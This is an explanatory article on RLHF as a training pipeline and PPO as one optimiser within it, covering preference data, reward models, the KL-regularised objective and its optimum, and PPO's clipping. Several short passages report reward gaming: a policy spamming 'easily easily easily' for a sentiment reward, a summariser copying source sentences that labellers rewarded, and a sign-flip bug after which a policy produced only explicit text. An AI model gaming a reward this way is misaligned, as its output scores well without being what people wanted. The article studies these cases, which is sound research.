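# RLHF as a Training Pipeline and PPO as One Optimiser Within It

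## The three stages of RLHF and the objective they share

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine-learning system towards goals that people can recognise but cannot easily write down as a formula. People compare samples of the system's output, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the system then learns to produce output that the second model scores highly. RLHF is best known for its use in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is one algorithm for the last step. Most early large systems used it, and many writers came to use "RLHF" and "PPO" interchangeably.

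RLHF predates today's chatbots. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing agents on people's choices between video clips a second or two long. About an hour of such feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, which had no ready-made scoring rule. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) then applied the method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, training it to continue stories in a given style and to summarise articles. Most later work is modelled on InstructGPT, which was built from the larger GPT-3 and introduced in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They also preferred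 an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

Authors divide RLHF into stages differently. Ouyang and colleagues list imitating written examples, training a reward model, and reinforcement learning. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), a critique of the method, lists collecting comparisons, training the reward model, and fine-tuning the language model against it. The critique's division has the advantage that every stage concerns preferences, and imitating examples becomes a separate step that usually comes first.

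### The policy and its starting point

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response $y$ is the product of these steps:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each available action a probability. A language model is a policy if we treat the prompt as the situation and the response as the action. This setting is simpler than a robot's or a game player's. In the InstructGPT setup, the model receives a prompt and writes a response, the response is scored, and the episode ends.

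After pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token of internet text, a model is a poor policy for answering questions. The RLHF Book, an online textbook by Nathan Lambert, gives an example in which the base version of Llama 3.1 405B is prompted with the opening words of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and a note on the 2009 calendar. A model trained further from the same base gives the name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

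Most of that change in format can come from supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write example responses, and training raises the probability that the model gives to each token in them. The InstructGPT team collected about 13,000 prompts with responses written by contractors. The resulting model is the policy that later training starts from, and a frozen copy of it serves as the reference policy, which the trained policy must stay close to.

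SFT is usual but not strictly necessary. Ziegler and colleagues ran most of their summarisation experiments directly from the pretrained model, without any example summaries. Training goes beyond SFT because imitation has limits. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, point out that good written responses are expensive, and that qualities such as tone, politeness or creativity rarely have a single correct response to imitate. People often find it much easier to say which of two responses is better than to write an ideal one.

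### Collecting comparisons

The first stage turns prompts and a model's responses into preference data, which records which response a judge preferred. Liu and colleagues reproduce a record from PRISM, a public dataset of people's judgements on many language models. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that the information might be out of date. The person preferred the second answer. The record contains the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one, but not the person's reasons or how strong the preference was.

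For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and the data company Scale AI. It chose them partly for how well their rankings matched the researchers' and how well they spotted sensitive content. The contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, with ties allowed. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36. Across about 33,000 prompts, that makes roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs, before the team dropped the ties.

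| InstructGPT training data | Prompts | From labellers | From API customers | What people added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written response |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 responses |
| Policy optimisation (PPO) | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

As the last row shows, policy optimisation needs prompts but no human labels, because the reward model scores whatever the policy writes. Christiano and colleagues rejected direct human scoring of every action as prohibitively expensive, and label counts from language models support their judgement. Ziegler and colleagues used at most 60,000 labels for a run in which the policy wrote two million responses.

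Asking labellers to choose between responses on the same screen avoids most of the problems with scoring each response separately. Ziegler and colleagues tried scores from 1 to 10 in an earlier version of their system and gave them up. A score can carry more information than a choice, but two good labellers often used the scale differently, so that one person's 6 was another's 8. Many scores clustered on a few values such as 7 and 8, so careless workers could pass quality checks by guessing those values. The scores also drifted during training, because labellers adjusted their standards as the policy's output changed. Christiano and colleagues likewise found that comparisons were easier for people to give in some domains, and just as useful for learning what they preferred. The InstructGPT labellers also rated each response from 1 to 7, but the reward model was trained on the rankings.

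Comparisons do not make people agree. Ziegler and colleagues asked for the best of four responses, where random choice would produce agreement 25% of the time. Pairs of labellers picked the same response 38% of the time when judging how positive a story continuation was, and 46% of the time for summaries of Reddit posts. Pairs of the paper's own authors managed 62% and 61%. Those are people who had designed the task and discussed it at length, and they still parted on nearly four choices in ten. (The figures come from the paper's appendix. Its main text gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between authors and labellers, for which the appendix has 44% and 38%.)

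Ouyang and colleagues report higher agreement, 72.6% among the labellers who produced the training data and 77.3% among a separate, unscreened group. These figures don't necessarily show a great improvement on 2019, because they probably measure agreement on pairs of responses, where chance alone would give about 50%.

Researchers dispute what disagreement among labellers means. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* identifies three assumptions in the standard practice: that each person has a preference about a given response, that the labelling task captures it, and that pooling the labels of people who disagree recovers the true signal. Each assumption can be false. For example, a labeller with no view on two nearly identical answers must still choose one, unless the interface allows ties. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) draws on earlier language research to argue that labellers may disagree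 because a prompt is ambiguous or because they hold different values, and that averaging their labels then hides a real division of opinion.

Even when labellers agree, they may agree on the wrong thing. In the summarisation experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, labellers preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. Every later stage worked as intended on those labels, but the model mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source. The researchers suspected that some labellers checked for copying because it was a quick way to make sure a summary was accurate. The labels also don't represent the preferences of people in general. Ouyang and colleagues write that their procedure fits GPT-3 to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers. They also told labellers to put helpfulness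 first during training, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the reward model learned different priorities from those the team later measured.

### From comparisons to a reward model

The second stage uses the preference data to train a reward model, a network that assigns a single number $r(x,y)$ to any prompt $x$ and response $y$. Developers usually start with a language model and replace its final layer, which produces next-token probabilities, with one that produces a single score. InstructGPT used a reward model of 6 billion parameters for policies of every size, including the one with 175 billion. A reward model as large as the biggest policy had proved less stable to train and would have needed far more compute to run.

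No label contains a score, so the scores need a link to the choices. The standard link is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. It makes the probability of a choice depend only on the gap between two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

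Here $y_1 \succ y_2$ means the judge prefers $y_1$. With a gap of 0, each response has an even chance of winning. The better response has a 73% chance with a gap of 1, 88% with a gap of 2, and 98% with a gap of 4. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings likewise predicts how often one beats the other.

The formula also follows from a simple model of a noisy judge, set out in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026). In this model, a person perceives each response's worth as its true reward plus a random error, and picks the response that looks better. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the choice probabilities are exactly those of the Bradley-Terry model.

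Training then looks for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a winning response $y_w$ and a losing response $y_l$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over all pairs. If the reward model already puts the winner 2 points ahead, the loss on that pair is 0.13. With equal scores it is 0.69. If the model has the pair the wrong way round by 2 points, the loss is 2.13, and the correction to the gap is about seven times as strong as in the case where the model was right. Confident mistakes therefore do most of the work in training.

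Ouyang and colleagues split each ranking into pairs, so each response appeared in several of them. When they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. They fixed this by treating all pairs from one prompt as a single training example, which also saved computation because the network had to process each response only once.

To test how well reward models predict labellers' choices, the same team split its labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of labellers whose data they had seen with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the left-out group with 69.6%. Labellers agreed with one another at a similar rate, so a reward model predicts a labeller's choices nearly as well as another labeller would. It is still wrong on more than a quarter of comparisons.

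The Bradley-Terry model is an assumption, and sometimes a doubtful one. It implies that people almost never err when the gap in reward between two responses is large. Christiano and colleagues thought this unrealistic, since people misclick and lose attention however obvious the answer is, so they assumed a 10% chance that the judge answers at random. With that correction, a gap of 2 gives the higher-reward response an 84% chance of being preferred, instead of 88%.

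A deeper problem is that labellers may want different things. If half of them firmly prefer short answers and the other half firmly prefer long ones, the pooled data show an even split and the best-fitting gap is zero, so a single score cannot distinguish this divided population from one that doesn't care about length. Liu and colleagues describe several repairs, the simplest of which multiplies the gap by a reliability number for each labeller. This helps when some labellers are careless, but much less when careful labellers want different things. The survey treats the right target in that case, whether an average, separate scores for separate groups, or something else, as an open problem.

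### Why the data fix only differences

Only the difference between two scores enters the formula, so adding 10 to every score changes neither the predicted choices nor the loss. Adding a different constant for each prompt also has no effect, because labellers only compare responses to the same prompt. The data therefore cannot establish that a response is good in itself. If all the candidates are bad, the least bad one still gets the top score. Rewards are also not a reliable guide to which of two answers is better when the answers are to different prompts, even if one reward is 3 and the other is 1.

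A trained reward model still outputs specific numbers, so its builders have to choose a zero point. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the labellers' written demonstrations averaged zero. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the rewards to have a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation, explaining that training did not fully determine the zero point.

The data can also test the size of the gaps between scores. Doubling every score would turn a predicted 88% chance into 98%, which the data could contradict. Rescaling the rewards afterwards removes this meaning. Ziegler and colleagues set the spread of their rewards to 1, so a gap of 2 in their system no longer stands for an 88% chance.

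### What the third stage tries to achieve

The third stage takes the starting policy, the reward model and a set of unlabelled prompts, and produces the finished policy. Training the policy only to maximise average reward can make its text useless. In a test by Ziegler and colleagues where the reward measured positive sentiment, an unrestrained policy answered every opening with high-scoring strings such as "easily easily easily".

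The usual restraint is a penalty on the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the trained policy puts more probability on responses that the reference policy rarely produces. Its unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. A divergence of 10 nats, which Ziegler and colleagues chose as the target for one of their tasks, means that the trained policy's responses are, on geometric average, about 22,000 times as probable under the trained policy as under the reference policy. For the 24-token continuations in that task, this is a factor of about 1.5 per token.

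The full objective, which the third stage tries to maximise, is the expected reward minus $\beta$ times this divergence:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

The coefficient $\beta$ is the amount of reward the policy must gain to offset each nat of KL divergence from the reference.

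Ziegler and colleagues give several reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's scores are meaningful. It also preserves variety. In their style tasks, people judged only the style, and the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic. The values of $\beta$ differ widely between projects. Ouyang and colleagues used 0.02 for InstructGPT. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for news summaries and 0.03 for Reddit posts, and for the style tasks they adjusted $\beta$ continually to hold the divergence at a chosen level. They also rescaled their rewards, so their values of $\beta$ cannot be compared directly with InstructGPT's.

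The objective for InstructGPT's main models had one more term, which rewarded the model for still predicting pretraining text well. The team added it because RLHF had worsened performance on some public benchmarks. The derivation below leaves this term out, as most of the literature does.

### The best possible policy

The objective has an exact solution that one can write down. Take a single prompt and drop $x$ from the notation. Define a new policy by multiplying each reference probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and dividing by the total, so that the results add up to one:

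$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

To see that nothing beats this policy, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

Now put this expression for $r(y)$ into the objective for an arbitrary policy $\pi$. The reference probabilities cancel:

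$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[ r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \right] = \beta \log Z - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)} = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The term $\beta \log Z$ is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So the objective reaches its maximum, $\beta \log Z$, only at $\pi = \pi^*$.

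To illustrate the formula, suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, and $\beta$ is 1.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × exp(reward) | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.179 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.292 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.529 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 2.793 | 1.000 |

The reference policy favours A, which has the lowest reward. The optimal policy favours C but still writes A about once in six attempts, because the objective penalises divergence from the reference. A policy that always wrote C would earn the full reward of 2, but its divergence of 1.609 nats would reduce its net value to 0.391. The untrained reference policy has a higher net value of 0.7, since it earns an average reward of 0.7 and incurs no penalty. The optimal policy has an average reward of 1.350 and a divergence of 0.323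 nats, for a net value of 1.027, the highest of any mixture of A, B and C.

The optimal policy depends on $\beta$. At $\beta = 2$ it is nearly uniform, with C at 0.353, while at $\beta = 0.5$ C rises to 0.801. The policy does not depend on the zero point of the rewards. If the rewards were 10, 11 and 12 instead of 0, 1 and 2, every product in the table would grow by the same factor, and the division would remove it. Comparisons cannot establish the zero point, but this does no harm to the objective because the best policy is the same wherever the zero point is set.

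Values of $\beta$ used in practice can put the optimum very far from the reference policy. With InstructGPT's 0.02, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's relative odds by $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$. A response could be that many times rarer than another under the reference policy and still be equally likely at the optimum if it scored one point more. The team trained for 256,000 episodes, which seems unlikely to have brought the policy anywhere near the optimum, so the point at which training stops may matter as much as the optimum itself.

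### Pipeline, objective and optimiser

No optimiser appears anywhere in the derivation. The optimal policy follows from the reference policy, the rewards and $\beta$, and PPO played no part in finding it. The optimiser enters for a practical reason, which is that nobody can carry out the sum in $Z$. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so even the 24-token continuations of Ziegler and colleagues come in about $10^{113}$ varieties. With three responses one fills in a table. With that many one needs a procedure that moves the policy towards the optimum from a limited number of samples, and such a procedure is what "policy optimiser" means. (Adam, the gradient-descent routine that Ouyang and colleagues used to train all their models, runs underneath and is a different thing.)

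What people loosely call "doing RLHF" thus involves three choices. The pipeline is the sequence of stages and what passes between them. The objective is the quantity to be maximised in the third stage, and the optimiser is the method used to maximise it. Liu and colleagues describe the last two similarly, saying that the objective "defines the target" and that PPO is a practical algorithm for approaching it.

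Ziegler and colleagues measured how closely PPO approaches the optimal policy. They used an artificial task in which a known formula supplied the reward, sampled many continuations from the reference policy, and reweighted them by $e^{r/\beta}$ to estimate the reward the optimal policy would earn. After two million episodes, PPO was still significantly short of that estimate, but longer training closed most of the gap. The comparison was possible only for modest divergences from the reference policy, because larger ones required too many samples, but it shows that the optimum and the optimiser's result are separate quantities that can be compared.

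An accident in the same project also shows that the objective is separate from the optimiser, because PPO optimised the wrong objective as readily as it would have optimised the right one. A code change reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so the objective now favoured fluent text with the lowest possible score. Labellers had been told to mark down sexually explicit material, and while the researchers slept, the model soon learned to produce nothing else, whatever the prompt.

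Descriptions of the RLHF pipeline generally leave the choice of optimiser open. Christiano and colleagues wrote in 2017 that, once the reward function is available, one can use "any RL algorithm that is appropriate for the domain". They used two older methods, A2C for the games and TRPO for the robots, so the paper to which later RLHF work traces its approach did not use PPO. The RLHF Book assigns the last step to "an RL optimizer of choice". In the tutorial by Zeng and colleagues, the listing for RLHF specifies only an "RL trainer", and the text then names PPO, REINFORCE, RLOO and GRPO as options.

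The choice of optimiser still matters. Optimisers differ in the resources they need, how stable they are and how close they come to the optimum within a given budget. Those that stop short of the optimum may also produce different policies. But these are differences in how well a method optimises an objective that the other parts of the pipeline have already set.

### Two uses of the word

Much confusion in the literature arises because "RLHF" has a wide and a narrow sense. In the wide sense, it covers any training of a policy on human preferences, whatever the optimiser. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026), for example, refers to "existing RLHF frameworks such as DPO". Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning in the ordinary sense. It still starts from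 the same objective, and its central step is the equation above that expresses the reward in terms of the optimal policy.

In the narrow sense, RLHF means the version with a separate reward model and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, usually PPO. This is the sense in "RLHF versus DPO", and Zeng and colleagues use it when their abstract lists RLHF and DPO as separate techniques. Liu and colleagues use both senses in one survey. They classify DPO as a one-stage method within RLHF, and a few lines later they discuss the difference in performance "between RLHF and DPO".

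The ambiguity matters because it affects what people conclude from experiments. A finding that DPO outperforms RLHF in the narrow sense applies to one combination of reward model, optimiser and settings. Readers who have the wide sense in mind may take it as evidence against learning from human preferences in general, or against the KL-regularised objective, which DPO shares. When comparing optimisers, it is safer to use "RLHF" in the wide sense and name the optimiser separately.

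The feedback in RLHF also need not come from humans. Liu and colleagues list reinforcement learning from AI feedback among the extensions of RLHF. In this method, a language model replaces the hired labeller in deciding which response is better. This changes the first stage, and may greatly change whose judgement the scores reflect and what errors they contain. Each record still consists of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one, so the reward-model loss, the objective and its optimum carry over unchanged.

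## PPO: how it works and the case for it

Several early systems learned from human preferences without PPO. Christiano and colleagues used A2C (advantage actor-critic) for Atari games and TRPO (trust region policy optimisation) for simulated robots. They chose these policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy's probabilities directly, because the reward model kept changing while the policy trained, and such methods had already worked on problems with a changing reward.

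A year later, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, used a different kind of method, based on DQN, which learns to predict the value of each available action and then usually takes the one with the highest prediction. They chose a variant of DQN that could start from recorded human play. The agent beat plain imitation in seven of nine games. However, the method was sensitive to the scale of the rewards, so the team had to rescale them every 100,000 steps to a spread they had found by trial and error.

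Ziegler and colleagues brought PPO to language models in 2019. Sun (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs*, argues that training a language model is harder than typical reinforcement learning problems because there are so many possible actions and so little feedback. In Sun's view, PPO's main advantage over value-based methods such as DQN is its stability, which comes from training on nearly fresh samples and changing the policy cautiously.

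A2C also trains on fresh samples, and DeepMind was still using it for language models in 2022. GopherCite, the question-answering system in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), gives a quotation as evidence for each answer. Before A2C training, raters found its first answer plausible and properly supported on 50% of factual questions and 36% of questions that asked for an explanation. After training, the figures were 61% and 46%. DeepMind also used A2C for Sparrow, the dialogue agent in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022). The Sparrow team tried a more elaborate optimiser, V-MPO, which used more computation without significantly improving performance. So PPO was the usual choice in these years, but it was not necessary for good results.

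### The policy gradient and its baseline

A2C, TRPO and PPO all start from the same calculation. The aim is to raise the average reward $R(y)$ of the responses that the policy writes. Since $\nabla \pi(y) = \pi(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y)$, the gradient of that average is itself an average over the policy's own samples:

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[R(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[R(y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y)\big]$$

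This means one can sample some responses and raise the log-probability of each in proportion to its reward, without differentiating the reward model or summing over all possible responses.

The estimate is correct on average but can be extremely noisy. Subtracting a baseline $b$ from every reward reduces the noise. It does not change the average, because the probabilities always sum to one and so $\mathbb{E}[b\,\nabla \log \pi(y)] = b\,\nabla \sum_y \pi(y) = 0$.

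The three responses from the earlier example show how much a baseline can help. A, B and C have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Comparisons don't fix the zero point of the rewards, so let the rewards be 10, 11 and 12. Suppose the policy stores one adjustable number per response, exponentiates the numbers and divides each result by the total to get probabilities. Sampling C then raises C's number by 0.8 times C's reward, while sampling A or B lowers C's number by 0.2 times the sampled response's reward.

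| Response sampled | Probability | Push on C, no baseline | Push on C, baseline of 10.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (reward 10) | 0.5 | −2.00 | +0.14 |
| B (reward 11) | 0.3 | −2.20 | −0.06 |
| C (reward 12) | 0.2 | +9.60 | +1.04 |
| Average | | +0.26 | +0.26 |
| Standard deviation | | 4.67 | 0.40 |

C is the best response, and both versions push it up equally on average. Without the baseline, though, four samples in five push C down, and rare, large upward pushes offset them. Estimating the average push to the same precision takes about 137 times as many samples without the baseline as with it.

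The advantage is the reward minus the baseline. Here the baseline is the policy's average reward on the prompt. One can calculate this average for three responses but must estimate it for a real model. PPO normally estimates it with a critic, a second network that predicts the reward still to come. RLOO and GRPO estimate it from other responses to the same prompt.

### Sampling, scoring and charging for divergence

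A policy gradient estimate is accurate only for the policy that generated the samples, so after one update the samples are slightly out of date. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) explains that standard methods therefore use each sample for only one update. Taking several steps on the same samples often changed the policy enough to ruin its performance. TRPO prevents this by capping the KL divergence between the old and new policies at each update, but TRPO is complicated and doesn't work with networks that use dropout (randomly switching off units during training) or share parameters between the policy and critic. Schulman and colleagues designed PPO to be as reliable as TRPO while using only ordinary gradient steps.

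Each round of PPO training for a language model starts with a batch of prompts (512 for InstructGPT). The policy generates a response to each prompt, and the software records the probability the policy gave to every token. The reward model then gives each finished response a single score, which counts as the reward for the last token.

The other tokens receive rewards too, because the usual implementation charges the KL penalty token by token. The reward at token $t$ is

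$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

with the reward model's score added at the end. With $\beta = 0.05$, a token that the policy has made twice as probable as it was under the reference policy costs 0.035, and a token that it has made half as probable brings in the same amount. Adding up the charges for a whole response gives $\beta \log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$, and the average of this sum over the policy's responses is $\beta$ times the KL divergence. Charging by the token therefore leaves the objective unchanged, and it shows where in a response the policy has moved away from the reference.

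GopherCite's developers added the penalty to the loss as a separate term instead of including it in the reward, and could adjust its weight relative to the A2C term.

### The critic and the advantage of each token

A score at the end does not show which tokens earned it. The critic helps by predicting, before each token, the total reward still to come. If $V_t$ is the prediction before token $t$, the change that the token brings is

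$$\delta_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t$$

with $V$ set to zero after the last token. A positive $\delta_t$ means that things look better after the token than the critic predicted before it. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) combines these changes with later ones:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The full formula also contains a discount factor, but RLHF systems usually set it to 1, so later rewards count fully. At $\lambda = 0$, a token's advantage relies entirely on the critic's next prediction to estimate later rewards. At $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel, and the advantage is the reward that actually followed minus the critic's prediction before the token.

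Suppose a response has four tokens and a final score of 2, and ignore the KL charges.

| Token | Critic's prediction before it | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.95 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.2 | −0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1.10 | 1.58 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The second token looks like a mistake, since the predicted reward falls from 1.2 to 0.4 after the policy writes it. At $\lambda = 0$, training would make the token less likely. At 0.95, a common setting, the token's advantage is positive because the response still ended well. A low $\lambda$ relies more on the critic's predictions at individual tokens, which helps only if the critic is accurate. A high $\lambda$ relies more on the actual outcome, which is noisy.

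The critic learns during the same rounds as the policy. Training moves its predictions towards the rewards that followed, usually by reducing the squared error.

### Clipped updates

The round ends with several gradient steps on the same batch. PPO tracks how far each token's probability has moved since the policy wrote the batch, using the ratio

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

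Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the batch. All the ratios start at exactly 1. PPO then maximises the average over tokens of

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With the usual $\epsilon$ of 0.2, the range is 0.8 to 1.2.

If a token's ratio has reached 1.35 and its advantage is +1, the two terms are 1.35 and 1.2. PPO takes the smaller, 1.2, which doesn't depend on the policy, so the token contributes no gradient. If the advantage is −1, the terms are −1.35 and −1.2. PPO takes −1.35, which does depend on the policy, so the gradient pushes the token's probability down without any reduction from clipping.

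| Ratio | Advantage | Term PPO uses | Effect on the token's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.35 | +1 | 1.2 (clipped) | None |
| 1.35 | −1 | −1.35 | Pushes it down |
| 0.70 | +1 | 0.70 | Pushes it up |
| 0.70 | −1 | −0.8 (clipped) | None |

PPO stops pushing a token's probability once it has moved far enough in the direction its advantage favours, but it always corrects a probability that has moved the other way. A token with a negative advantage can reach a ratio of 1.35 because all tokens share the same network weights, so training on one changes the probabilities of others.

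The clip doesn't strictly limit the ratio. Once a token's ratio passes the clipping threshold, that token's own gradient stops pushing it further, but updates for other tokens still can. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the clip as an approximation to TRPO's limit that avoids TRPO's heavy computation.

The clip has no effect on the first step of a round, when every ratio is 1 and the gradient is the ordinary policy gradient. It matters more when a team takes more steps per batch. Ziegler and colleagues went over each batch four times. The InstructGPT team split each batch of 512 responses into eight groups of 64 and used each group once. By the last group, the policy had been updated seven times since generating the responses, so the clip could still take effect.

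To test the clip, Schulman and colleagues trained small networks on seven simulated robot tasks. They scaled each task's scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1.

| Rule for limiting updates | Average score |
|---|---|
| No limit | −0.39 |
| Clip at 0.1 | 0.76 |
| Clip at 0.2 | 0.82 |
| Clip at 0.3 | 0.70 |
| Best KL penalty with a fixed coefficient | 0.72 |
| Best KL penalty with an adaptive coefficient | 0.74 |

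The unlimited version scored below zero because it did much worse than random on one task, so −0.39 exaggerates how badly it did on the others. The researchers also compared PPO with two other policy-gradient methods, A2C and ACER, on 49 Atari games. Judged by average reward over the whole of training, which favours fast learning, PPO did best in 30 games, ACER in 18 and A2C in one. Judged by the last hundred episodes, which reflect final performance, ACER did best in 28 and PPO in 19.

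These results made PPO an attractive default in 2019. They are weak evidence about language models, though, because the robots and game-playing agents learned from scratch, whereas RLHF starts with a policy that already writes fluent text.

### Two limits on how far the policy moves

PPO's clip and the RLHF objective's KL penalty both restrain the policy. The clip limits change from the policy that generated the latest batch, so its starting point moves every round, while the KL penalty discourages distance from a reference policy that stays fixed throughout training.

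The clip and the KL penalty can't replace each other. If a token's probability rises by 20% in each of ten rounds, it ends up more than six times as high without ever leaving the clip range. InstructGPT trained for 500 rounds, so the clip alone would hardly have limited how far the model moved from its starting point. The KL penalty limits that total distance, but it doesn't stop a single batch from causing a large and damaging jump.

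The term "KL penalty" adds to the confusion because it can refer to a penalty on divergence from either the previous policy or a fixed reference policy. Schulman and colleagues compared clipping with the first kind. Ziegler and colleagues used the second, and in some runs they adjusted its coefficient, $\beta$, because runs with the same $\beta$ and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference. Their controller changed $\beta$ by at most 2% at a time.

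The KL penalty ties the policy to its starting point, and it belongs to the objective rather than to PPO. GopherCite and Sparrow combined the same kind of penalty with A2C. PPO itself adds control over how much the policy changes in each round. Some of the credit PPO receives for restraining the policy therefore belongs to the penalty. Liu and colleagues write that PPO became dominant in early large systems because it could use a learned reward while controlling policy drift, and *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) likewise attributes its popularity to constraints that stop a model from straying destructively from its pretrained knowledge.

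### PPO-ptx

PPO-ptx, the version used to train the main InstructGPT models, also changes the objective but not the optimiser. It adds the pretraining term mentioned earlier, which the InstructGPT team hoped would reverse the losses on public benchmarks such as reading-comprehension tests. At each step, the team calculated the PPO gradient on a batch of responses and a second gradient that raised the probability of pretraining text. It multiplied the second gradient by 27.8 and added the two. Training used eight times as many pretraining examples as RLHF episodes.

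This reduced the drops in performance on all the benchmarks and barely changed labellers' preferences. The model outscored GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still trailed it on two reading-comprehension tests and on translation.

The team also tried a larger KL penalty, since holding the policy closer to its starting point might have preserved its abilities. This lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the reading-comprehension scores, probably because the KL penalty discourages every departure from the reference, including the ones labellers like, whereas pretraining text targets the abilities the model was losing. The pretraining term would work with any gradient-based optimiser, so PPO-ptx's results are not evidence for PPO in particular.

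### How close PPO comes to the best trade-off

A policy can earn more reward by moving further from the reference, so an optimiser should be judged by how much reward it obtains at a given divergence. In the three-response example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the optimal policy for $\beta = 1$ earns an average of 1.35 at a divergence of 0.323 nats. A policy with probabilities of 0.25, 0.15 and 0.6 earns the same average but diverges by 0.382 nats, which is 0.059 more than necessary.

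Ziegler and colleagues made this comparison for PPO on the artificial task described earlier, plotting PPO's reward at each divergence beside the estimated optimum. They used the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. The reward measured a classifier's confidence that a text was positive, and the classifier had been trained on Amazon reviews.

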